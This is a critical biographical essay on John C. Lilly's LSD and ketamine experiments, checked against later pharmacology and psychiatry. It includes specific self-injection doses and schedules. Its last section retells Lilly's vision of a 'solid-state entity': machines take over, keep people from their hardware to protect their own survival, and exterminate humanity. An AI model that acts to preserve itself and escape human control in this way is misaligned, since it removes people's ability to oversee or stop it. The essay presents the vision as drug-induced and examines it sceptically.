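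He then measured what share of each minute a dolphin spent making sounds. A drugged dolphin swimming alone in deep water was almost silent. When a second dolphin joined it, the share rose to about 70 per cent and stayed there for three hours, compared with about 10 per cent on a placebo. The drug seems to have made the dolphins respond more strongly to company, but the measurements did not show what, if anything, they were exchanging.

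Lilly put more weight on a single case. Someone had shot a female dolphin three times through the tail with a spear gun, and for two years afterwards she stayed on the far side of the pool from people. Forty minutes after an injection of LSD, she swam over to Lilly and looked at him with one eye out of the water for ten minutes. From then on she would come within five feet of people, instead of twenty. The therapists were delighted, because they had seen the same change in patients who trusted nobody. But Lilly did not compare her with a similar dolphin given a placebo, so the drug may have had little to do with the change.

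Howe refused to let Lilly give LSD to Peter. According to Radiolab, the money had started to run out by 1965 or 1966. The laboratory moved Peter to smaller tanks in Miami, where he soon died. Lilly closed the institute in 1968, the year he lost a government grant for the dolphin work. He gives other reasons for closing it in *The Scientist*. Radiolab also reports that publicity about the drugs, and about sexual contact between Howe and Peter, made the subject hard to fund for years.

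### Installing a belief

Lilly was still on NIMH's payroll in the early 1960s. According to DoubleBlind's *Was John C. Lilly a Genius or a Madman?*, he was one of the few people who could legally get LSD directly from Sandoz, the Swiss company that employed Albert Hofmann. He worked up to the tank in stages. In some early sessions he stared into a mirror and summoned other faces in place of his own, which he could sustain for about half an hour before he tired. He found the missing images most useful, because when one he called for would not come, he assumed that he had found a forbidden subject.

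Lilly first took LSD in the tank on St Thomas, at a dose of 100 micrograms. He floated naked, in darkness and silence, in seawater warmed almost to skin temperature. In the belief experiments that followed, he left at least thirty days between sessions, and sometimes several months.

For each session, Lilly chose an assumption that he did not hold and that most scientists would reject. Beforehand he wrote it down or recorded it as an order to himself. Under LSD he treated it as true. Afterwards he spent weeks analysing what had happened, sometimes with his former psychoanalyst.

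Lilly began by assuming that his body could look after itself. In sixteen sessions he felt that he left it behind, for twenty minutes to two hours at a time. During the first eight he explored what seemed to be other universes. In the later ones he dropped the idea of travelling, and his thoughts and feelings seemed to spread until they filled all of space. He explained this by saying that the brain has limited circuitry, and that with nothing to see or hear, the parts that normally handle the senses were free for thinking.

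Next he assumed that other beings controlled humanity, and he seemed to meet them. Some were so vast that his whole life was an instant to them. Others, closer to his own size, arranged when people would discover things like nuclear energy, DNA and LSD. Some of these wanted humanity to survive, while others were willing to sacrifice it in their experiments. "We are an ant colony in their laboratory," he wrote. He twice tried a stricter version, in which larger minds controlled every human being from second to second, and both times he was so frightened that he abandoned it. In one of those sessions he felt he was a single element in an enormous computer.

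He also did the reverse and looked for beings inside himself. He found his parents, teachers, wife and children, all arguing. After weeks of analysis, he concluded that they were the same beings he had met outside, and that he had projected them outwards to avoid taking responsibility for parts of his own mind. When he told himself to travel into the future, he found only his own wishes. He also travelled back through his childhood and the womb to fish and protozoa, and admitted that this route came from his knowledge of biology.

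Lilly ended by assuming that everything in these sessions had happened inside his own brain, though he added that a solitary experiment could never prove it. He was right, and for the same reason the sessions could not show that the beings were real. The sessions do suggest that a belief adopted beforehand can determine what a person sees under LSD, but the evidence comes from one man who knew what he expected to find.

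In a better-controlled case, a subject with migraine, probably Lilly again, took LSD and saw shadowy figures come out of the darkness on his right, the side of his headaches. He decided that they were entering through a hole between universes. When he looked again later without the drug, the right side of his visual field was still distorted, but no figures came. Lilly concluded that the migraine caused the distortion, while loneliness and a belief in visitors produced the figures.

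### What belief can do, and where it stops

Lilly drew his best-known saying from such sessions. He wrote that in the province of the mind, "what one believes to be true is true or ...", which a person finds by experience and experiment. On the back cover of *The Center of the Cyclone*, a book for general readers, Lilly (1972) called this the main point about every kind of inner journey, whether by LSD, meditation, hypnosis or dreaming.

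The saying is reasonable if read modestly. Someone who expects to meet beings under LSD may well have the experience of meeting them. A student who is sure she cannot do mathematics will give up early and be proved right. Neither case makes anything true outside the mind, as Lilly learned after a session in which the phrase "the key is no key" struck him. He pictured his mind as a building full of locked rooms, stopped looking for keys, and turned each room inside out through its keyhole. Afterwards he felt so free that he left his real doors unlocked, and someone robbed him.

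So Lilly held that bodies have definite limits. People have to eat and breathe whatever they believe, and the planet's surface has its own properties. He extended the saying to groups of connected minds, since people who share a belief can make it true among themselves, as they do with money. But their bodies and the planet still limit them. Investigators find these limits by experiment, agree on them and tell everyone else. Lilly called the result consensus science.

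In 1967 Lilly wrote only that experiment would determine the limits of belief. By 1972 he had added that these limits are "further beliefs to be transcended", and that the mind has no limits. The additions make his statement much less useful as a guide, because a believer whose belief fails can always decide that he has met one more limit and must try harder.

Lilly had a second rule that could have protected him when, less than ten years after writing it, he was trying to warn the President about a message from another part of the galaxy. The rule was that a good model of the universe matches the universe, and feeling certain about a model doesn't show that it does. In his view, awe, reverence and certainty are metaprograms that a person can attach to any model, including a bad one. He wrote that an explorer of the mind should not proclaim as final truth anything he finds there about non-human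 beings, thought transference or life after death, because he may only be finding what he needs.

Lilly left open whether the mind is wholly inside the brain. He later called the view that it is the contained-mind hypothesis, and the view that it also receives information from outside by unknown routes the leaky-mind hypothesis. In 1972 he proposed using the isolation tank to decide between them. The experiment would isolate one person completely, account for everything that went in and came out, and see whether any information remained unexplained.

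A colleague could test this by sealing a random number in a distant room, asking the floater to report it, repeating the trial many times and recording every failure. Lilly's belief sessions included no such test. Under either hypothesis, one would expect a man who has just ordered himself to see alien beings to have a vision of them, however vivid. In the 1960s Lilly preferred the hypothesis of a contained mind and tended to assume that telepathy had played no part.

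### How much of the model is metaphor

Later research has corrected or supported some of Lilly's factual claims. He said the human brain had 13 billion neurons and about five times as many glia, its supporting cells. More recent counts are about 86 billion neurons and a similar number of glia.

He did better with his guess that LSD adds random noise to the brain's circuits. He thought the brain turns this noise into signals by drawing on memory, which was how he explained people who heard the voice of God. In 2017 Michael Schartner and colleagues reported that LSD, psilocybin and ketamine all make the brain's magnetic activity more varied than usual. This is consistent with Lilly's guess, though varied activity isn't necessarily random.

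People also find signals in noise without any drug. In *Another White Christmas* (2001), Harald Merckelbach and Vincent van de Ven told students that Bing Crosby's "White Christmas" might be faintly present in white noise, then played them only the noise. About a third reported hearing the song. Lilly had described the same effect with voices, and it offers a simple explanation of why he heard so much English from his dolphins.

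At the upper levels, however, nobody can find a metaprogram in a brain and count it, and two observers might divide the same person's habits into quite different programs. Lilly partly conceded this when he listed three ways of sorting programs, used by physiologists, psychoanalysts and educated people in general, and said that the choice among them depends on the observer's own metaprograms.

The philosopher John Searle turned this point into a general objection in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990). He argued that people read computation into objects. They could match the moving molecules of a wall to the steps of a word-processing program, so saying that the brain runs programs tells us nothing. David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that matching what actually happened is not enough. A real computer would also have gone into the right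 next state if its inputs had been different. In Ashby's terms, the whole rule f has to hold, and a wall would fail that test.

In *The Empty Brain* (2016), the psychologist Robert Epstein argued that the brain does not store memories as a computer does. In his view, learning a Beethoven symphony changes a person so that she can play it, but does not store a copy in her head. Blake Richards and Timothy Lillicrap answered in *The Brain-Computer Metaphor Debate Is Useless* (2022) that the two sides mean different things by "computer". A brain is plainly unlike a laptop, but computer scientists use the word more broadly, for anything that works out suitable functions of its inputs.

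Granting Lilly the wider sense does not solve his problem, because his method depends on the narrow one. A laptop keeps its program in memory, as a file that a programmer can edit. In a brain, the same connections between cells store what a person has learned and process information, so there is no separate file to edit. Lilly's own results also suggest this. He describes a patient whose childhood had left a circular program, in which fear of a mother who abandoned the child led to fear of a father who hit the child, and back again. On 200 to 400 micrograms of LSD, the patient replayed the circle until the fear wore off. The improvement lasted two to four weeks before the old program returned.

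### Whether LSD loosens beliefs or sets them

Lilly remarked that LSD tended to fix researchers in the beliefs they already had. He thought this happened because the drug excites the brain's reward systems and quietens its punishment systems, the start and stop zones he had mapped in monkeys. Whatever a person is thinking at the time then feels good, so he thinks it more. In the same way, he overvalues ideas that other people suggest and the people themselves. Lilly estimated that this overvaluation fades over two to six weeks. He warned that with a dose every week or two for months, it would not fade, and ordinary life would come to feel unpleasant.

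Robin Carhart-Harris and Karl Friston proposed something close to the opposite in *REBUS and the Anarchic Brain* (2019). They start from the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and gives more weight to the predictions it estimates to be most reliable. They argue that psychedelics reduce the weight of deep, general beliefs, such as a depressed person's conviction that she is worthless. Evidence that she would normally explain away can then change her mind.

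The two accounts may describe different stages. Carhart-Harris and colleagues found in 2015 that LSD made volunteers more responsive to suggestion, as Lilly had said it would. A person who is easily influenced during a session can afterwards become settled in the beliefs they formed there. Christopher Timmermann and colleagues, in *Psychedelics Alter Metaphysical Beliefs* (2021), surveyed people before and after they attended psychedelic ceremonies. On average they moved away from the view that the world is purely physical, and much of the change remained six months later. But people who sign up for a ceremony may already be looking for such a change, and the setting and the people around them could have encouraged it.

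Hugh McGovern and colleagues come closest to Lilly's worry in *An Integrated Theory of False Insights and Beliefs Under Psychedelics* (2024). They argue that the drugs can make an idea feel like a sudden insight whether or not it is true. None of this work directly tests Lilly's remark about researchers, but it gives reason to think that he described the danger correctly, and that a man who took the drug alone, with beliefs he had chosen himself, was badly placed to avoid it.

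### A report that cost a grant and found a public

*Programming and Metaprogramming* began as Lilly's final report to NIMH on five years of salaried work. He had tried out its ideas in seminars at medical schools, at the Jewish Theological Seminary in New York, and at Edgewood Arsenal, the US Army's centre for chemical weapons. About thirty people's wages depended on his grants, so he wrote cautiously. He called himself "the subject", left out most of what he had felt, and began with a long, heavy introduction designed to stop the usual reader from reaching the sessions.

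Lilly believed that his report contributed to the loss of his dolphin grant in 1968, and he heard that people were telling stories about what LSD had done to his brain. By then new laws had ended private research with the drug, so before he left for Esalen he went to the Maryland Psychiatric Research Center, where he could work with LSD under government control.

Meanwhile, Lilly had given a mimeographed copy to Willis Harman, a Stanford engineer interested in mysticism. That copy reached Stewart Brand of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, and Brand sold his first batch in a few weeks. Lilly doubted that the cheaper newsprint edition would sell, but it sold several thousand copies, and readers had told one another to skip the introduction.

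Several people asked Lilly to rewrite the book in plainer language. One attempt became *The Center of the Cyclone* and another became *Simulations of God*. When Julian Press reissued the original in 1972, Lilly left the text unchanged and added a new foreword, in which he called the book a doorway he had passed through and could not go back through.

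## The ketamine experiments of the 1970s

By the early 1970s new laws had made LSD very hard to study, but any American doctor could prescribe ketamine. Lilly came to it as a patient with migraines, which struck about every eighteen days and lasted some eight hours. When one began while he and Toni were running a workshop at Esalen, he asked his friend Craig Enright, a young physician, for help. Enright wanted to try the new drug on the pain while Lilly was in one of the institute's isolation tanks.

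Enright injected ketamine into Lilly's shoulder and left the tank door open to check that Lilly stayed afloat. Lilly writes in *The Scientist* that within ten minutes the migraine pain seemed to move out of his head to a spot a few feet away. It came back after twenty minutes, and Enright gave him a second injection. This time Lilly felt that he left his body and met beings who told him to keep using the drug for his education. After a third injection, they told him to use it to change his beliefs and promised to free him from migraine in return. Lilly told Enright only that the treatment had worked, and Enright gave him a supply to take home.

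Lilly says he had no migraines during the thirteen months of experiments that followed. In 2013, Shazia Afridi and colleagues found a much smaller benefit in a trial of 18 people with migraine. A ketamine nasal spray made their aura (the disturbed vision and other symptoms that can come with an attack) less severe but no shorter.

In January 1983, Lilly told *Omni* magazine that Enright had started him on ketamine. Enright was the only person Lilly had confided in about his visions. The psychiatrist Karl Jansen reports in *Ketamine: Dreams and Realities* (2004) that Enright died in 1978, the year *The Scientist* came out, when his car went over a cliff. Lilly thought the car was at fault, not a drug.

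### What Lilly reported at each dose

For the first few months, Lilly took single doses several days apart, while Enright and several other young researchers worked alongside him. His results are descriptions of his own sessions, and they do not predict what the same dose would do to anyone else.

Lilly noticed almost nothing at 10 milligrams, and at 20 his skin tingled. At 30 he saw images when he closed his eyes. They were flat and colourless at first, then gained depth, colour and movement. In the tank they continued like a film, and strange creatures and people gradually appeared in it. He could change the film on purpose, but some of it seemed to come from a source he did not control. At first he assumed that this source was in his own brain.

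At 75 milligrams he entered the scenes he had been watching. He lost track of his body and found himself in a meadow of purple plants under a violet sun, where two brilliant white beings put thoughts directly into his mind. He asked whether they were real or a product of his wishes. They answered that he had constructed their shapes and would have to find out for himself whether there was anything more to them.

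At 150 milligrams the "I" disappeared, and Lilly became part of a "We" that had grown bored with the void and made one universe after another. The early ones contained only light. "We" shrank one of them until the light circled back on itself and became a particle with mass, and later universes had enough particles to produce minds. Lilly called this state the Network of Creation. At 300 milligrams he reached a state he could not describe. He labelled it the Unknown and stopped studying higher doses.

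Lilly always knew how much he had taken and raised the dose expecting each increase to take him further, so his expectations may have strongly influenced the four thresholds. In a fairer test, someone else would have filled the syringes in random order, and a third person would have sorted the transcripts without knowing the doses. The dialogue may also not be verbatim. In it, one of the white beings says that Lilly has written a book about human simulations of God, but *Simulations of God* came out in 1975, after the experiments had ended. Either he had already finished the manuscript or he added the line later.

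### A safety rule and how Lilly dropped it

Enright once took 100 milligrams after deciding to go back to the origins of humanity. For twenty minutes he jumped up and down with bent knees, howling like a chimpanzee, while Lilly recorded the noise and hoped Enright would not attack. Enright said afterwards that he had been defying a sabre-toothed tiger. In the version Lilly told Omni, the animal was a leopard and the howling lasted twenty-five minutes.

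The two men concluded that under ketamine a person's body can carry on with whatever it was doing after the person loses touch with it. They made a rule, which Lilly later named the First Prime Directive, to take the drug only in the tank and never without a second person present. Lilly and Shurley had already used a "safety man" in the 1950s.

Lilly and Enright separated for a time, and Lilly continued alone. He began taking several doses in one session and found that their effects added up. After a week of daily sessions, he entered the visions more easily and had begun to value them more than his dealings with other people. He also came to believe that the two beings wanted the experiments done. Injecting himself became so automatic that he could do it while still watching the images. One supplier noticed how much he was asking for and refused to give him more, so he found others.

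Lilly already called this effect overvaluation, and had warned in the 1960s that frequent doses of LSD could make it last. He failed to see the same danger in ketamine because he felt normal again within about an hour. He decided only later that each dose left a slight effect for several hours, too faint for him to notice, and that this had trapped him. Someone trapped this way finds it hard to stop, because the friends who tell him to stop are part of the outside world, which he now considers less important.

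Lilly also believed that a scientist must investigate inner reality as well as outer reality. He called this a "metabelief operator", a belief that governed which other beliefs he took up. It gave him a reason to continue whatever happened, because he could treat each bad outcome as something that needed more research, and he repeatedly did.

### The pool

One day a man named Phil telephoned the house because he felt strongly that he had to speak to Lilly. Toni went to find her husband and saw him face down in a pool heated to 110°F (43°C). She got him breathing again with mouth-to-mouth resuscitation, which she had read about three days earlier. Blood and water poured from his mouth and nose. In the helicopter to the hospital, he believed it was the year 3001 and that cars ran on water.

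Lilly thought he had fainted from standing up too quickly. Hot water can cause fainting, but Toni told the doctor that Lilly had also been taking ketamine. Lilly later attributed the telephone call and the article to coincidence control, without asking how often Phil had such feelings when nothing was wrong.

In hospital, Lilly had severe pain in his abdominal wall, where he had been injecting ketamine. Neither he nor the doctors could explain it. He later decided he had become allergic to the drug, because an antihistamine stopped the pain.

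Toni told Lilly that ketamine had taken over his life and that she could no longer be responsible for keeping him alive. He spent a short time in Louis West's psychiatric institute, promised West he would stop, and went home. Then he started using it again, mostly in the isolation tank, thinking Toni did not know.

### Three weeks of hourly injections

Lilly describes his heaviest period of ketamine use twice. In one chapter he injects himself every hour, day and night, for three weeks. He becomes convinced that machine life elsewhere in the galaxy is interfering with humanity, and he flies east to warn the government. In a later chapter he takes 50 milligrams every hour for twenty hours a day, leaving four hours for sleep, for three weeks. That run ends when he learns that he has fallen on the shelf by his bed and forgotten the fall. He adds that he took "some five hundred doses".

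Hourly injections around the clock for 21 days would come to 504, and twenty a day would come to 420. Lilly's total fits the first schedule, but he attaches it to the second. DoubleBlind instead gives twenty-two hours a day for three weeks, or 462 injections. In 1998 Lilly told Jansen that he had once taken ketamine for twenty-two hours a day for six weeks, which would make 924 doses at one an hour. He told Omni that he had been on it for as long as a hundred days straight.

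Lilly may have been describing two separate runs. Jansen's book treats them as separate, but his *A Review of the Nonmedical Use of Ketamine* (2000) mentions only one month of almost hourly injections. Some details suggest two runs. During the twenty-hour run, Lilly watched Elliot Richardson on television and thought he was a powerful member of the government, and Toni took Lilly to see *Executive Action*, a film about a plot to kill President Kennedy. Richardson resigned as attorney general in October 1973, and the film opened that November. The round-the-clock run led to a telephone call meant for President Ford, who took office in August 1974. If Lilly saw the film when it was new, the twenty-hour run came first by many months, though he describes it second. But he could have seen the film later, and Richardson still appeared in the news after resigning.

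Lilly probably injected himself about once an hour for several weeks, since all his accounts agree on that. The exact figures look like estimates from memory, as he was injecting by habit, forgetting his own falls, and in no condition to keep count. His chronology of that year is not much more reliable.

In Lilly's account, the television picture seemed to grow brighter when Richardson spoke, and Lilly concluded that machines in another part of the galaxy were controlling him. When the channel went blank for a minute, he took it as a demonstration of their power. Some scenes in *Executive Action* also seemed to brighten, as if they were meant to teach him something. For several days he thought he was a visitor from the year 3001. Clothes and paintings looked like museum pieces to him, and he briefly searched for the time machine that had brought him.

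Lilly also harmed other people. A friend brought a new girlfriend to the house, and Lilly walked up behind her and fondled her breasts. He presents this as the act of a naive child and says more about the friend's failure to accept Lilly's altered state than about the woman.

### Withdrawal and a bicycle

Lilly kept injecting ketamine during another workshop that he and Toni had agreed to give at Big Sur. He sat withdrawn, feeling like an extraterrestrial observer, while Toni did most of the teaching. She told a friend that she could have left an ordinary man who did such stupid things, but not a genius. When asked later what living with him was like, she said that she sometimes yearned for trivia.

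By then his suppliers had grown wary, and friends who were storing ketamine for him refused to hand it over. He went through what he calls a severe withdrawal. One of his best friends compared him to an alcoholic who could not get a drink, and he angrily denied it. About a year after his first injection, he turned to a related drug that lasts much longer. He does not name it in the book, but he told Omni that he had taken 42 milligrams of PCP (phencyclidine).

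Lilly injected the drug when Toni was out and did not realise how slowly it would take effect. Toni then called for help because he had fitted a lock to the fuel cap of their camper van and not given her the key. He cycled down the canyon, as happy as a small boy, and gave it to her. As he followed her down the road at about thirty miles an hour, the chain came off and locked the back wheel. He broke his collarbone, his shoulder blade and three ribs, and punctured a lung. He told Omni that he was in a coma for five days. He then spent twelve weeks in bed at home, and the experiments stopped.

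Near the end of *The Scientist*, one of the beings announces that Lilly has given up such experiments, but he did not give them up for good. In 1983 he told *Omni* that he could ski and run his computer while on ketamine, and Jansen found him still using it at 83. In the introduction he wrote in 1996, more than twenty years after he nearly drowned while using ketamine, Lilly described it as "recommended for use in the isolation tank".

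### How ketamine acts on the brain

Nerve cells excite one another mainly by releasing a chemical called glutamate. One of the proteins that respond to it, the NMDA receptor, contains a channel through which charged particles enter the cell. Ketamine blocks the channel by entering it while it is open. David Lodge and his co-workers reported in 1983 that ketamine weakens excitation through this receptor, and other groups later showed how it blocks the channel. Lilly could not have known any of this during his experiments.

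Ketamine blocks a signal that excites brain cells, and a surgical dose makes people unconscious. But many researchers think lower doses act first on cells that restrain other cells, so those other cells fire more. Jansen cites brain scans in which the outer brain was very active while parts of the older, more emotional brain may have been quiet. He connects this with the "high indifference" that Lilly felt among the beings, a calm without love or fear.

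Sam Vesuna and colleagues studied the sense of leaving the body in *Deep Posteromedial Cortical Rhythm in Dissociation* (2020). When they gave mice ketamine, cells in a region towards the back of the brain began firing together one to three times a second. A patient with epilepsy who felt detached from their body before seizures had a similar rhythm in the matching region, and electrical stimulation there brought on the feeling. This is good evidence that activity inside the brain can produce the experience, though it comes from a single patient.

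Pharmacology also supports Lilly's guess about an effect too faint to notice. The visions fade quickly because ketamine moves out of the brain into other tissues, but the body takes about two and a half hours to get rid of half a dose. An hour after an injection, roughly 76 per cent is still there. With one dose every hour, the amount in the body just after an injection approaches

1 + 0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 4.2 doses.

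On the twenty-hour schedule, Lilly would have had about 200 milligrams in his body each time he injected 50. The body also turns ketamine into norketamine, which blocks the same receptor and, according to Jansen, can take at least a week to leave some very heavy users. Tolerance would have weakened the effects, but the build-up helps explain why Lilly found that his separate thresholds merged during the three weeks, and why the visions took about three days to stop afterwards.

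### Delusions and dependence in other people

In 1994 John Krystal and colleagues gave 19 healthy volunteers a placebo and two doses of ketamine on different days, without telling them which was which. Ketamine briefly produced symptoms like those of schizophrenia, along with detachment and poor memory. Beck and colleagues, in *Association of Ketamine With Psychiatric Symptoms* (2020), combined the results of 36 such studies, which had 725 volunteers in total, and found a large temporary rise in psychotic symptoms.

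The result closest to Lilly's case comes from a 2006 study in which Edith Pomarol-Clotet and colleagues interviewed 15 volunteers on ketamine and on placebo. Ketamine distorted the volunteers' perception without causing full hallucinations, but nearly half had ideas of reference, the feeling that ordinary events carry a special meaning for oneself, as Lilly felt about his television. The same year, Philip Corlett and colleagues suggested that this happens because ketamine disturbs the signal the brain uses to mark surprising events, so trivial things seem to matter. Volunteers whose frontal cortex reacted most strongly to surprises on placebo were the most likely to have such ideas on ketamine.

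These volunteers took ketamine once or twice, under supervision, and researchers usually exclude anyone with a history of psychosis. Even patients receive far less than Lilly took. In a 2023 trial for severe depression, Amit Anand and colleagues gave two infusions a week for three weeks, so a patient weighing 70 kilograms would have received about 210 milligrams in all. Lilly took 21,000 milligrams in three weeks on his lower schedule.

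Studies of frequent users are closer to Lilly's habits. For *Consequences of Chronic Ketamine Self-Administration* (2009), Celia Morgan and colleagues followed 150 people for a year, comparing frequent, occasional and former ketamine users with users of other drugs and with people who took none. Frequent users had the most delusional symptoms, followed by occasional and then former users. Frequent users also had more dissociation, and those whose use increased over the year did worse on some memory tests. The symptoms were mostly mild, and people who already have unusual beliefs may be more drawn to the drug.

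It is well established that ketamine can cause dependence. In a 2012 review, Morgan and Valerie Curran described 30 daily users. Of these, 28 had tried to stop and failed, and 12 reported withdrawal symptoms such as anxiety, shaking and sweating. In *The Landscape of Ketamine Use Disorder* (2025), Rebecca Harding and colleagues surveyed 274 people who reported a current or past ketamine problem. When they stopped, 71 per cent had cravings and 62 per cent had low mood. More than half had suffered "K-cramps", a severe abdominal pain that might explain Lilly's pain better than an allergy does. The survey cannot show how common these symptoms are among all users, because it recruited people who already thought they had a problem.

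Lilly told Jansen that addiction was "a lousy concept" and that he had stopped when he wanted to. But in his own book he breaks a promise to stop, hides his use from his wife, continues after nearly dying, and stops only when his supply fails and he ends up in hospital. Psychiatrists today would probably call that a severe ketamine use disorder, although a memoir is not enough for a proper diagnosis.

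He also told Jansen that ketamine had never made him paranoid, and that his fears of a machine plot were "just ideas I was having". Jansen disagreed about the paranoia but did not think Lilly had become psychotic in the full sense. Jansen would expect a true drug-induced psychosis to outlast the drug, and Lilly recovered quickly whenever someone cut off his supply. He preferred the diagnosis "ketamine intoxication with paranoia", but accepted that many psychiatrists would diagnose psychosis. Lack of sleep could have worsened Lilly's symptoms, since sleeping four hours a night for weeks can make people suspicious and confused without any drug.

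None of this research explains why Lilly's visions were about computers. Marcia Moore, a well-known New Age author, took ketamine every day in early 1978 and slept about three hours a night. Jansen quotes her as saying the drug worked mainly on the emotions, and she called herself the priestess of a loving "Goddess Ketamine". When she visited Lilly, he told her she had better be very strong to play that game. In January 1979 she walked into a forest at night, injected all the ketamine she could find, and froze to death.

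Jansen attributes the difference between their visions to the people who had them. Lilly was already rather distant before he tried ketamine, and he spent much of his time alone in a tank. According to Jansen, ketamine users often talk to light bulbs, furniture and computer screens, but most do not experience a reply.

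## The message about the solid-state entity

About two years before the message, Lilly had described its starting point without alarm. In a preface dated February 1972, he wrote that no computer could yet metaprogram, by which he meant run hundreds of thousands of programs at once under one central control. People still chose what the big solid-state machines did, how they worked and what went into them. "Eventually, we may construct a metaprogramming computer, and turn these choices over to it," he added, before moving on to another subject.

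The message he brought out of the isolation tank begins with the same handover and follows it to the end of life on Earth.

### From servants to a single mind

In the third edition of *The Scientist*, the message fills pages 147 to 150. It opens with a question about the purpose of human existence. Lilly doesn't answer it, and instead describes people as watery organisms living in a thin layer on top of "the solid-state earth itself", a globe of silicon, iron and nickel. This list wrongly omits oxygen, which makes up about 30 per cent of the Earth's mass and is mostly in the rock. But the description groups computers with rock and people with water, and the rest of the story depends on that division.

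In the mid-twentieth century, people build computers as servants to do arithmetic, logic and strategic planning. Towards the end of the century, they build machines that can reason, write their own programs and finally "self-metaprogram", revising their own controls as a person can. People let these machines run more and more of society because the machines do it well. They hand over the mines, then the parts factories, and then the assembly plants, after which the machines can build more of themselves without help.

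In Lilly's account, people lose control of the machines through maintaining them, without any rebellion or decision to surrender. Satellites, radio and cables link the machines until no person or group can control what happens inside them. Programmers respond with better debugging programs, which let the machines correct their own software and so make the programmers less necessary. The linked machines eventually become the solid-state entity, or SSE, a single mind for the whole planet, though Lilly does not say when. The SSE eliminates whatever threatens it. It also keeps people away from its hardware, because it realises they would try to make it protect their survival at the expense of its own.

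The rest of the story has dates.

| By | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2100 | People live only in domed cities, where the entity supplies their air, water and food. |
| 23rd century | The entity decides that the air outside threatens it and throws the atmosphere into space. The oceans evaporate and follow. |
| 25th century | The entity can move the Earth out of its orbit and no longer needs sunlight. It eliminates the cities one after another until nobody is left. |
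| 26th century | The entity is in contact with others of its kind and steers the planet through the galaxy to find them. |

The domes have a special atmosphere by 2100, a century or more before the entity removes the air outside. Lilly does not explain why people would need one so early.

Lilly did not insist on the dates. After dictating the message, he thought of it as a projection into the future and a "teaching story" from an unknown source in the galaxy. He was firmer about the warning he drew from it, that people would eventually become obsolete if they developed such a machine any further.

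### Signals from elsewhere, and a theory of good and evil

Along with this forecast, Lilly believed that solid-state civilisations elsewhere in the galaxy were already influencing the Earth, and that good and evil depend on what each form of life needs to survive. A reader can accept any one of these ideas and reject the others.

He believed in the distant civilisations before he received the message. On a flight to Los Angeles he injected ketamine in the lavatory and then did what he called the Cyclops exercise. He pressed his forehead and nose against the mirror until his two eyes merged into one, and concentrated on its pupil. Soon afterwards the pilot pointed out the comet Kohoutek. Lilly received a message from the comet that in thirty seconds it would shut off all the electronic equipment at Los Angeles airport. The pilot then announced that the airport's landing aids and communications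 had failed, and the plane landed at Burbank instead. Next morning Lilly heard on the news that a TWA airliner had crashed and burned at Los Angeles, and that everyone had escaped.

A TWA Boeing 707 did crash-land and burn there on 16 January 1974, but no one died. The crash helps to date the flight, but Lilly is the only witness to the comet's threat. He had just taken ketamine and could easily have been wrong about whether the threat came before or after the pilot's announcement.

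In Lilly's theory, every kind of intelligent life broadcasts its own programs for survival, and suitable minds and machines pick them up. Water-based life needs liquid water, which is rare and which a planet can keep only at the right distance from its star. Solid-state minds can live in a vacuum, at extreme temperatures and under heavy radiation. More of the galaxy's matter had therefore become intelligent in solid-state form than in water-based form, and the solid-state signals were stronger. Each computer that people built was another receiver for those signals.

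Lilly knew of no way for such signals to travel. An engineer could have looked for their effects by running the same program on two identical computers, one inside a metal box that blocks radio waves, and comparing the results. Lilly proposed no such test, and his claim that the signals travelled by means unknown to science would have let him explain away a negative result.

Lilly found the solid-state influence seductive as well as hostile. His example of a typical broadcast is "Develop these machines and let them take care of you." According to these broadcasts, the machines were there to serve people, and making them bigger would make people safer. This fits the forecast, in which people give up control in return for one convenience after another. It is also the most believable part of Lilly's theory of influence, because a salesman could make the same promise without any extraterrestrial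 influence.

On page 152 Lilly writes that he began to see good and evil as "matters of local custom", and that perhaps people should go ahead and create the solid-state entity. He then says that he gave in to the solid-state influence for a time, so he may have regarded this thought as one of its effects. The argument is weak in any case. Different organisms need different conditions, as salt water suits cod and kills wheat, but that does not make killing several billion people a matter of custom. Lilly did not act as if it did, since all his remedies are attempts to keep people and other organisms alive.

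### Why war and whaling fitted the theory

Lilly applied the theory to war. The armed forces of the United States, Russia and other nations were coming to depend on computers. He concluded that people fought one another because they had tuned in to the survival programs of solid-state life instead of their own. He expected the computers to use their control of warfare to increase their numbers and importance, until people had little part in war.

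The growth of military computing has a simpler explanation. In *Of Other Networks*, Shiga draws on the historian Paul Edwards to describe how nuclear missiles cut warning time so much that the response had to be almost automatic. SAGE, a computerised system for detecting Soviet bombers, became the model for 25 more systems in the 1950s and 1960s. A general who fears the enemy's faster machines has good reason to buy faster ones and let them make more decisions, whether or not the machines have aims of their own. Lilly was right that war could drive the handover of decisions to machines, but computers cannot explain why people fight, because people fought for thousands of years before computers existed.

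He explained whaling in much the same way. Salt water and damp, salty air destroy electronics, so a power that wanted the Earth for machines would have to get rid of sea creatures, the sea itself and eventually humanity. Lilly writes that he "finally understood" the killing of whales as part of this programme. But whalers hunted whales to sell the oil and meat, and crews in sailing ships had nearly wiped out several species before computers existed.

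In Lilly's vision, water-based civilisations were broadcasting too, though more weakly. He believed that whales and dolphins had become very good at receiving their messages over fifty million years of survival, and relayed them to any human who could tune in. He thought people who opposed war and whaling were already receiving them.

His evidence was a series of coincidences. Two dolphins leapt out of the water at La Jolla ten minutes after he began meditating on a cliff. Whales or dolphins appeared off Big Sur on every trip he made to Esalen, and killer whales at marine parks refused to perform when he was there. On an earlier boat trip in the Virgin Islands, after taking LSD, he felt a vast presence in the sea a few minutes before the captain sighted a finback whale feeding her calf. Dolphins and whales are common off California, and Lilly gives no sign that he wrote down his feelings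 beforehand or counted the times when nothing followed.

The best of these stories involves the actor Burgess Meredith. One morning in Malibu, Meredith told the Lillys he had dreamt that a dolphin beached itself below his house, and that his wife and the neighbourhood children pushed it back out to sea. While they were discussing the dream, someone shouted from the beach. A dolphin had come ashore, and Toni Lilly helped Meredith's wife and the children push it back. The account is Lilly's, and the tribute Meredith wrote for a later edition does not mention the incident. If it happened in that order, it would be a remarkable coincidence. At the time, Lilly attributed the dream to his own work with dolphins and the word "Dolphin" on the number plate of his motor home. He started to regard such events as messages only after ketamine had persuaded him that the mind is not contained in the brain.

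Near the end of *The Scientist*, Lilly describes a future almost the reverse of the one in the machine message. Young researchers learn the languages of whales and dolphins, which have passed down stories for thirty million years, including accounts of spacecraft that landed in the sea. The whales teach people how to join the galaxy's networks, and nations settle their disputes. Lilly ends the story by saying he has "imagined a future". He made up the whale story deliberately but felt he had received the machine message, though this difference does not make either future more likely.

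### The forecast as an argument

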